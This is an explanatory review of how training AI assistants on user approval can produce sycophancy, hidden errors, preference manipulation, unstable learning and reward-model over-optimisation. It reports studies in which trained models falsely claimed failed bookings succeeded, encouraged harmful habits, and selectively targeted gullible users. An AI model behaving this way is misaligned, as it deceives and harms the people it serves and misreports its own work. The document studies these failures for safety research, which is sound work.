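The researchers tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. The researchers then drew several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less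 common on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect. The 30–40% figure is less informative about ordinary use because the model had been instructed to agree or to correct.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest λ that keeps training from increasing such agreement. In the worked example, λ is 0.25 when the user is wrong, which lowers the reward for agreeing from 0.65 to 0.40, the same as for correcting the user. A model that already agreed with half of all mistaken users would therefore continue to do so. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors. The derivation assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and they leave measuring the penalty's benefit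 to future work.

### What users cannot see or do not check

Users in the worked example see the whole response and prefer agreement. Approval can also mislead because people judge only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log, which is all the user reads. A visible error lowers the user's opinion. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. A trusting user assumes it never tried, so training on that user's choices rewards hiding errors.

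Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The user overestimates how well the policy did, and the policy scores higher as a result. The opposite fault, overjustification, is when the policy sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss the next steps. They prove that if no policy both looks best and is best, any policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that a given state of the world always looks the same to the user.

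More feedback doesn't necessarily help. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so a user can't show that they object to the suppression by choosing between logs, however many times they choose. In four toy cases where ordinary training failed, training that accounted for the user seeing only part of what happened found the best policy in three, though in one of those it did so by luck.

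Users can check answers against other sources, but their choice of which answers to check also creates an incentive. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it advertises. Suppose a user expects a repair to cost $1,000 and the model's evidence points to $2,000. A model reliable enough to put 90% of the weight on its evidence and the rest on the user's expectation would answer $1,900, while one that should put only 50% on its evidence would honestly answer $1,500. Answers further from the user's expectation therefore make a model look more reliable. If the user checks every answer equally often, the company does best when the less reliable model exaggerates by answering above $1,500.

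If the user checks surprising answers much more often than answers near the figure they expected, the company's best policy is to shift some answers towards what the user already believed. Nothing in this model rewards agreement, so a penalty that only cancelled a bonus for agreement would not remove the incentive to shift answers. The result describes the best policy for a company that anticipates how its users check, but it doesn't show whether any company trains its models this way.

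### Changing what users want

An assistant can also win approval by changing the user's standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how ordinary training can reward this. In its model, the user's reward function depends on a state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur breaks even after two exposures and is ahead after three, so it converts him whenever it plans for more than two steps.

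The original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he came to believe it, while the converted Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best for both, and we can't tell from the numbers which of them should count. If the material were mathematical proofs, which a student dreads at first and then enjoys, the same numbers would describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts and find a weakness in each.

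| Judge each action by | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at that moment | Rewards moving users to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The user's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it invites influence |
| The user's preferences at the start | Can lock in views the user would have outgrown |
| The preferences the user would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping the user improve on them |
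| Preferences at that moment, with all influence forbidden | May permit little except doing nothing |
| The immediate reaction only | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences treated as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All possible preferences, each of which must favour the AI over its absence | May permit only doing nothing |

They liken standard RLHF to judging responses by the preferences the user ends up with, because people compare responses after reading them, when a response may already have persuaded them.

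Recommender systems can learn to influence people without being instructed to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by the users' original preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the other 1.99. The long-term system gained engagement largely by shifting users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. When the researchers also rewarded it for satisfying users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, its engagement score fell to 5.28 and its score by original preferences rose to 6.21. The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting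 tastes would increase engagement, so it shows that the incentive can arise but not how strong it is on a real platform.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering causally. Tampering is possible when a recommendation can change a user's opinions and the changed opinions lead to more reward later. A system exploits this possibility if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations couldn't change opinions.

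Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Articles from the opposing side made the simulated users more partisan. With a left-wing user, the system first tested reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked but which hardened their views, and spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not polarise centrists. Training repeatedly produced this strategy, even though a simple rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source scored about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, but language models trained on simulated feedback have since learned to game that feedback too.

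Personalisation could make this kind of influence more precise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each person wants, but acknowledges that such systems might gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically useful directions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. Such limits would also restrict good influence unless the baseline allowed for it.

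### The time horizon

The time horizon is how far ahead a system counts rewards. Most assistants learn from judgements of single responses or sessions, which *Position* argues overvalue immediate comfort and smooth conversation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) similarly objects that existing methods ignore how people's preferences may degrade over time. A longer horizon solves the problem when the harm eventually lowers the reward. For example, clickbait attracts clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only the immediate reward always chooses it, while one that also counts later rewards can learn to avoid it.

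When harming the user raises the reward, a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to cause the harm. Suppose that the student from the earlier example, who likes 80% of full solutions and 50% of hints, asks ten questions a week when relying on full solutions and five when given hints. Full solutions then get 8 likes a week and hints get 2.5, a much wider gap than the 0.8 to 0.5 for a single response. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a user whose preferences can change irreversibly. If the system can get more reward per step in the long run after the change than it ever could without it, causing the change is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon.

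A short horizon is also hard to enforce. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a prediction task in which a worse guess now makes later targets easier. Learners given ordinary short-sighted training did not exploit this, as intended. When the researchers trained several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, the learners often began to exploit it, because selection favoured those that had made their own later targets easier. In a simulated news service, the same procedure made users' interests drift earlier and further. By the same logic, a company that trains only on single responses but keeps whichever version of its assistant retains the most users may be selecting for long-term influence.

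### When approval and benefit agree

Learning from approval need not produce flattery, because reactions carry information about what helps people. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Users can also discount flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models two people with opposite views who consult an assistant that leans towards each person's view. If they judge its bias correctly on average, its advice doesn't mislead them on average and brings their choices closer together. If they underestimate the bias, their choices converge less, and a large enough error would push their choices further apart.

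Overriding people's reactions also causes problems, because someone else must then decide what is good for them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks for fast food. Refusing respects her earlier wish but denies her the right to change her mind. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's preferences. A tutor or therapist also has to influence people to be of any use.

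These are good reasons to keep using reactions, but they don't make approval a safe target. Maximising approval leads to the most beneficial strategy only if that strategy also has the highest average approval. In the worked example, mistaken users would have to approve of corrections more often than of agreement, so their approval rate for corrections would have to rise from 0.40 to above 0.65. How often users are wrong affects the gap in average approval but not which strategy is ahead. If the assistant also sometimes mistakenly corrected users who were right, and this lowered their approval from 0.70 to 0.68, approval of justified corrections would have to exceed 0.73.

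Light optimisation raises benefit under a weaker condition, which is that approval and benefit are positively correlated across the model's current responses. This follows from taking g to be benefit in the covariance formula. Such a correlation is often plausible, but the improvement may not last under stronger optimisation. The example shows this if it includes a third strategy, a curt one with an approval of 0.30 and a benefit of 0, and the policy starts with equal chances of all three. Training at b = 0.15 then raises average benefit from 0.47 to 0.62, mainly because curt responses become rare. At b = 0.01, the policy almost always agrees, and average benefit is 0.40, lower than before training.

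## Theory: why learning from noisy reactions becomes unstable

In the worked examples so far, the learner knew each strategy's true average approval. A real learner can only estimate this from a limited number of reactions. Learning is unstable when the preferred strategy keeps switching, drifts away or locks in early for no good reason. For example, a tutor's learning is unstable if it moves from hints to full answers because a few students happened to be in a good mood, rather than to adapt to a change in its students.

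A learner can settle permanently on the worse option after very little bad luck. Suppose users like 60% of brief answers and 50% of detailed ones, and the learner tries each style once and then always uses the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the user dislikes the brief answer and likes the detailed one. The average for brief is then 0, and the average for detailed always stays above 0 because it includes a like, so one learner in five never tries brief answers again after the first two reactions. Continued exploration prevents this, but it also means giving some worse answers.

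### Too few reactions

A common standard for comparing two strategies is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of ratings needed for each strategy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a strategy with 52% approval from one with 50% takes about 9,800 ratings per strategy. A user who gave one rating a day would need 54 years to rate both strategies that many times. Rare reactions require even more data. If users react with a heart to 0.10% of messages, detecting a rise to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million messages per version. A large product can collect that many, but no single user can supply them. Strong preferences are much easier to detect, since distinguishing 70% approval from 50% takes only about 90 ratings per strategy.

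The usual remedy is to pool reactions across users and start each new user from a prior, as CODuel does. This biases the estimates for new users towards other people's tastes. If the prior puts approval of hints at 60% and counts as much as 20 reactions, the estimate for a student who likes only 30% of hints will be 45% after 20 reactions and 36% after 80.

### How far each reaction moves the estimate

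Many learners keep a running average m of each strategy's reward and update it after each reward r by

m ← m + a(r − m),

where the step size a sets how far one reaction moves the average. If a single reaction has variance σ², the long-run variance V of the average satisfies V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ², so V = σ² · a/(2 − a). This never shrinks to zero, however many reactions arrive, because old reactions keep fading from the average.

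The table assumes true approval rates of 0.60 and 0.50 and normally distributed estimates. It also assumes that the learner gets a reaction to both strategies in every round, which makes learning easier.

| Step size | As noisy as a plain average of | Rounds with the wrong ranking | Rounds to absorb about two-thirds of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 reactions | 37% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 19 reactions | 27% | 10 |
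| 0.02 | 99 reactions | 8% | 50 |

With a step size of 0.3, the ranking flips roughly once every five rounds. With 0.02, it flips about once every fifty, but the learner also takes correspondingly longer to adapt to a real change in the user.

The best step depends on how fast users change. If the true approval rate follows a random walk, the step a with the smallest average error satisfies a²/(1 − a) = q/σ², where q is the variance of the rate's change from one round to the next. For likes and dislikes with approval near 50%, a step of 0.02 is best when the rate typically moves by 1 percentage point per round. For a step of 0.3 to be best, the rate would have to move by about 18 points per round, and few people change their minds that fast.

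*AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) used a step of 0.3 in a chatbot that surveys people about campus life. The chatbot sorts each reply into one of five states, by its quality and whether it improved on the last one, and then picks one of five question types, at random 30% of the time. The reward is the change in a quality score that combines length, first-person words, emotional intensity and specific detail. After at most 15 exchanges, the chatbot discards what it has learned about the person and returns to starting values from 96 earlier conversations.

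The reset confines any mistake to one conversation, but it leaves at most 14 updates for 25 combinations of state and question type, eight of which had no earlier data. In the most common state, a low-quality reply with no clear improvement, a general invitation to continue had the highest starting value, 0.476, based on a single earlier exchange. Asking for specifics had a value of 0.288, based on 112 exchanges. If the invitation leaves quality unchanged the first time AURA uses it, its value falls to 0.7 × 0.476 = 0.33, so one neutral reply is enough to make AURA prefer acknowledging what the person said, which has a value of 0.348.

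The starting values also leave out all declines in quality, while the later updates include them. A question type that lowers quality as much as it raises it therefore starts with a positive value that drifts down as AURA uses it, which makes AURA more likely to switch to types it has used less.

Tang and Shang tested AURA on language models playing four kinds of student, with 20 conversations per version. From the first reply to the last, quality rose by 0.070 with 30% exploration and by 0.087 with 15%, and fell by 0.006 when the chatbot drew question types at their earlier frequencies. Only the version with 30% exploration differed significantly from this baseline (p = 0.044), because its results varied less, and the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The version with 15% exploration lost 0.116 over the last five exchanges, which Tang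 and Shang attribute to locking in too early. That is plausible because it asked only two or three random questions per conversation, but it also had more room to decline, since its average quality over those exchanges was the highest.

### Credit, delay and missing reactions

A user's positive reaction doesn't show which part of a response caused it. About 65% of the earlier questions used to build AURA combined more than one action, such as thanking the person and asking for an example, but AURA credits the whole change in quality to the main action. If the main action was asking for an example but the thanks caused the improvement, AURA still learns to ask for examples more often.

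FABLE, the selector from Jin and colleagues, spreads credit across the components instead. In their customer-service test, a version that learned about each full combination separately had an alignment score of 0.695, slightly but significantly below full FABLE's 0.717. Even FABLE can't separate the effects of components that always occur together. To find out whether students like warmth or hints, a tutor has to vary them independently, sometimes giving a cold hint or a warm full solution.

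Delayed reactions can make an assistant overcorrect. For example, a user might want 400-word answers but get 500-word ones, and the assistant might cut 30% of the reported excess after each reaction. If reactions are immediate, the excess falls to 70 words, then 49, and soon disappears. If each reaction arrives ten answers late, the assistant makes eleven cuts of 30 words before it receives a reaction to the first shorter answer, and the length falls to 170 words. Later corrections then make the answers too long again. In this model, a ten-answer delay makes the swings keep growing whenever the correction exceeds about 15%. A 3% correction avoids overshooting, but halving the excess then takes 18 answers, compared with two for 30% cuts and immediate reactions. Developers can also use a faster signal, such as a thumbs-up instead of an exam result, but a thumbs-up measures the user's satisfaction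 rather than how much the user benefited.

Which users react matters as much as when they react. If 80% of users like a new style and rate 1% of responses, while the 20% who dislike it rate 10%, then 71% of the ratings are negative. If a more prominent button leads the satisfied users to rate 6% of responses, the negative share drops to 29%. A learner could therefore abandon the style and later bring it back even though no user's opinion had changed.

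If developers know how likely each user is to give a rating, they can correct for this by weighting each rating by the inverse of that probability. At the original rates, each rating from a satisfied user would count 100 times and each one from a dissatisfied user 10 times, so a few ratings could dominate an update. Asking a random sample of users for ratings gives cleaner data but interrupts them, and some will have left already. Of the 96 conversations used to set AURA's starting values, 28 ended after one exchange, so they provided no evidence about how a question changes the next reply.

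### Changing users and old data

Non-stationarity is change over time in the users, their preferences or the meaning of their reactions. Chen and colleagues distinguish non-stationary bandits, whose reward distributions can change over time, from adversarial bandits, where an opponent can change the rewards. Most users aren't opponents, so an assistant usually doesn't need to guard against the worst possible sequence of reactions. A milder remedy is to forget old reactions, either with a constant step size or by using only the most recent ones, but this causes the permanent noise shown in the table.

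Old reactions can also become outdated when the product changes. Jin and colleagues require the meaning of each action and the feedback scale to stay fixed while FABLE learns. Suppose a developer upgrades the underlying language model, and "be concise" now produces two sentences instead of two paragraphs. FABLE would still give full weight to earlier reactions to concise answers, even though the product no longer behaves that way. Starting again would solve this, but it would also discard evidence that is still valid.

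Data from an older policy also reflects that policy's mix of responses. If the old tutor gave hints 5% of the time and the new one gives them 50% of the time, the old log contains too few hints to represent the new tutor. Developers can weight each logged response by π_new/π_old, which is 10 for a hint and 0.53 for a full answer. This makes the estimate of the new tutor's average reward correct on average, provided that students react as before. But in a log of 1,000 responses, the 50 hints then carry half the total weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 190 equally weighted responses. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the original error.

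Weights can't help with a strategy the old tutor never tried, or with students who have changed since. Fresh on-policy data avoids most of these problems, but developers have to collect it for every version and use it quickly, as the coding-tool company Cursor does with its short training cycle.

### Policies that shape their own data

A policy also influences the data it learns from next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names distribution shift and unstable optimisation as central problems of RLHF because the policy trains on samples from its own current behaviour.

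This feedback loop can also work by changing the user's interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in each item as a number that can rise or fall each time the system shows the item. Interest is weakly degenerate if its distance from its starting point reaches arbitrarily large values, and strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of interest rising further when it is high and falling further when it is low.

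In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the system showed five items at a time. A click raised the user's interest in an item, and a missing click lowered it. With every method except random choice, the recommendations and the user's top interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. They built this reinforcement into the simulation, so the result shows how a system can speed up such a process but not how common the process is.

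Random exploration usually slows the narrowing, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find the items that reinforce themselves fastest. Even purely random recommendations eventually degenerate in this model. To prevent degeneration for certain, the system must limit how often each item appears, so the supply of new items must grow at least in proportion to the number of recommendations. A news site might have enough new items, but an assistant with six response styles would run out if it retired each one after a fixed number of uses.

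A loop can also form within a single conversation. In *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025) study a system that chooses a language model for each reply until the user is satisfied or a step limit is reached. Each reply changes the next prompt in ways they assume nobody can model, so their version of LinUCB picks the best model for the current prompt and ignores later effects. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, but this measure, like FABLE's, does not count any damage a reply does to later prompts.

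### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model adds another source of instability, because training can push a policy into behaviour that the reward model scores inaccurately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of responses, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which served as the true reward, rose and then fell. Smaller reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

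With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward closely followed

d(α − βd) for choosing the best-scoring of n responses, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects how quickly errors erode it. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, it reaches 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5.

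This happens partly because selecting high scores also selects errors that inflate the score. If a score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. But under these assumptions the true reward would still keep rising, so something else must cause the fall. One likely cause is that an optimised policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

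More data allows more optimisation, but only slightly more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy with M comparisons and a KL budget of K can gain at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow roughly with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

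In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, although log M did almost as well at 99.0%. The fit was still about 95% when a third of the labels were randomly flipped. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy, so the result may not carry over exactly to training on people's reactions.

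Developers can also collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated four rounds of this with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In the first round, the true reward became negative when the policy moved far from its starting point. In the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive when each round had restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation appears consistently across training methods and model sizes.

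The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the original policy each time. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the policy failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Pooling makes each round of reward-model training require more computation, and restarting gives up the possible gains from continued training. The simulated judge never changed its preferences, so old comparisons stayed valid. Real users' preferences can change, so pooling could bring back the problem of stale data.

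### Limits on each update

A KL penalty reduces how strongly a policy responds to errors in the estimated reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two strategies with equal probability, and the estimate wrongly puts one of them 0.1 ahead. Training raises the probability of choosing that strategy to 88% with a penalty weight of 0.05, but only to 55% with a weight of 0.5. The larger weight equally weakens the response to a real difference of 0.1. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

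A penalty for moving away from a reference policy limits the total change if the reference is the original model, but only the speed of change if it is a recent version. If each update multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.1, the probability of flattery rises from 50% to 99% in 50 updates, though no single update changes it much. PPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version, so it can prevent sudden swings and still allow steady drift.

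Larger batches average out more of the noise. In the earlier example, where the two strategies get hearts on 0.12% and 0.10% of responses, going from 10,000 to 100,000 responses per strategy cuts the chance that the worse one gets more hearts from about three in ten to less than one in ten. But the data for each update then takes ten times as long to collect, and users may change in the meantime.

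A fallback default keeps the system on a known strategy until there is strong evidence for another. For example, developers might require the other strategy to lead by two standard errors. Suppose two strategies have approval rates of 0.60 and 0.50, and each has received 50 reactions. If the default is the better strategy, a learner that follows the higher average would leave it 16% of the time, while one that requires this margin would leave it about 0.1% of the time. But if the default is the worse strategy, the margin reduces the chance of leaving it from 84% to 16%.

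Developers can also keep some users' reactions out of training and use them only to test the result, though this leaves less training data. If approval rises among the users whose reactions trained the system but not among the held-out users, the system has probably learned noise. If some users stay on the previous version, developers can tell whether approval changed because of the update or for another reason, such as exams starting that week.

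If an update does harm, developers can roll back to the previous version, but detecting the harm takes as many reactions as detecting an improvement of the same size. A team that rolled back whenever the new version's measured approval was lower would reject half of all new versions that were equally good. These reversals are also a form of instability. Rolling back also doesn't undo what users have learned or become used to.

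FABLE has a stricter rule for writing a preference into its lasting memory, where it can affect many later conversations. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. Someone who checks at ten evenly spaced points and acts on the first significant result has a false-alarm rate of about 19%. FABLE instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, however often anyone checks. To compare concise with detailed answers, it takes two actions that differ only in that respect and lets w be the difference between their features. The interval at round t is

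wᵀμₜ ± βₜ · √(wᵀΛₜ⁻¹w), where βₜ = R + √(log(det Λₜ / det Λ₀) + 2 log(1/α)).

Here μₜ is the current estimate of the user's weights, Λₜ is its precision matrix, and R limits how far the true weights can be from the initial estimate. FABLE records the preference only when the whole interval is on one side of zero and FABLE has received a minimum number of informative reactions. Jin and colleagues prove that the chance of ever recording a preference in the wrong direction is at most α, under the same assumptions about feedback and noise as their regret guarantee.

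Preferences take longer to record with this feature. With a single weight, a noise variance and starting precision of 1, R = 1 and α = 0.05, an estimated preference of 0.4 takes about 114 reactions to record, compared with 24 for a single ordinary interval. In the customer-service test, turning the feature off lowered the alignment score from 0.717 to 0.686. The simulated customers kept the same preferences throughout, so the test doesn't show what happens when a recorded preference goes out of date.

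### Stable learning of the wrong target

All of these measures help the learner follow its reward more reliably, whatever the reward is. In the earlier flattery example, always agreeing scored five points higher on approval but had less than half the benefit. About 1,400 ratings per strategy are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that approval lead. With larger batches and smaller steps, the system would settle on agreement more reliably. Held-out users would confirm the choice because they like agreement too. If an update made the assistant correct people more often, approval would fall and a rollback rule based on approval would reverse the update. FABLE's rule could accurately record a preference for agreement.

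Better information can make the outcome worse. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender given the exact rate at which each item would change the user's interest drove interests to extremes fastest. A recommender given the user's exact current interests was next, followed by Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound method, which both learned from clicks and kept trying items whose appeal was uncertain.

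## Experiments that train models on simulated users

Researchers usually test whether approval training produces harmful behaviour by having a second language model play the user, because testing on real people would mean giving some of them harmful advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the central experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, and repeated the basic experiment on Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and are far behind current assistants, so the results are better evidence of what this kind of training can do than of how today's assistants behave.

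### Conversations, ratings and updates

Each round of training started with new conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice. The model being trained responded, and in two of the four settings the simulated user wrote back. A language model taking the user's point of view then rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, and left out the rest. They updated the model on these labels and used the new version in the next round. They used ratings because language models were bad at following instructions to give only an occasional thumbs up or down, as real users do.

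Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated responses lets a rare behaviour spread fast. Suppose 160 simulated users want to hear that they can go on gambling, and eight of the 160 responses mildly encourage them. If those eight get the highest ratings and the top ten responses become the positive examples, a behaviour found in 5% of responses makes up 80% of them.

The update method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Many training methods need people to compare two responses to the same prompt. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, which is what a thumbs button provides. Its name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For a response y to a prompt x, KTO calculates

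r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

which is positive if the model in training gives the response a higher probability than the reference model π₀ does. It then assigns the response a value of

σ(β(r − z)) after a thumbs up, or σ(β(z − r)) after a thumbs down,

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models. Training raises the average value, so it makes liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely. If it raises the probability of liked responses crudely, z rises as well and cancels the gain. The model has to pick up what sets the liked responses apart.

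Because the curve flattens at both ends, examples far from the reference point z have little effect on the model. With β = 0.1, the value Williams and colleagues used, a response 50 units above or below z has about 1/38 of the effect of one at z. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps KTO ignore mislabelled examples, though it can also ignore correct ones that are hard to learn. The flattening does not protect against feedback that consistently rewards the wrong thing.

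### What the models learned

The experiment had four settings.

| Setting | Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wants approval to continue | Encouragement, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | False reports of success, or attempts to put the user off booking |
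| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Advice that leaves out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their political views | Strong agreement, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing. In the booking setting, the user couldn't see the tool's error message, much as the user in the theory of hidden failures sees only the log. Mentioning the error tended to earn bad ratings, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, question whether the trip was a good idea, or carry on as if it had never tried to book.

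In the action-advice setting, the model influenced user approval less directly. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely the user was to take a harmful action after reading the response. Users who took the action had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model received more reward when it made the action more likely.

Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming, which means getting good feedback by misleading or influencing the person who gives it. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost always behaved well, except for some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The problem isn't specific to one model or update rule. It also appeared in all three sizes of Gemma-2, with less tuning of the training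 settings, and an earlier version of the experiment, which trained only on the best conversations instead of using KTO, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

Conversations in the main experiment contained only one or two responses from the model. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm didn't rise noticeably further. This result is only weak evidence against the formal argument that longer horizons strengthen the incentive to influence users, because a model whose training is unstable may fail to find a strategy that would increase its reward.

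### Targeting through personalisation

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This was least realistic in therapy conversations, since many people who ask for help would appreciate an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups and gave the model notes about each user, like those an assistant with a memory would have. Susceptible users, described in the notes as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly, while the others, described as independent, rated good advice highly.

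In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the model learned to encourage susceptible users in harmful behaviour even when they made up only 2% of users, while treating everyone else appropriately. It treated susceptible users about as badly at 2% as it did when their share was larger. In their online summary of the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of susceptible users in the data matters more than their share.

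The mechanism is ordinary personalisation. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 2 points and lowers anyone else's by 2. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 1.92 points, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would do best to advise them all well. A model that can tell them apart could raise the average by 0.04 points by encouraging only the 2%. A developer who watches average ratings would hardly notice this, and one who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

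A model can use almost any cue to tell susceptible users from others. In one test, half the users were susceptible, and the only difference in the notes was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users whose notes described them as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Deleting sensitive traits from a stored profile is therefore a poor defence if harmless facts are correlated with those traits.

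In another test, the opening situations were identical, so the model had to find out during the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded harmful behavior. It was less precise in targeting susceptible users than when it had a reliable cue.

The result resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, except that nobody planted it.

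### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback and remove the harm. They mixed in data from two public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe responses, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

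Filtering worked better. Before each update, the researchers removed the conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the versions' advantages didn't add up when they were combined.

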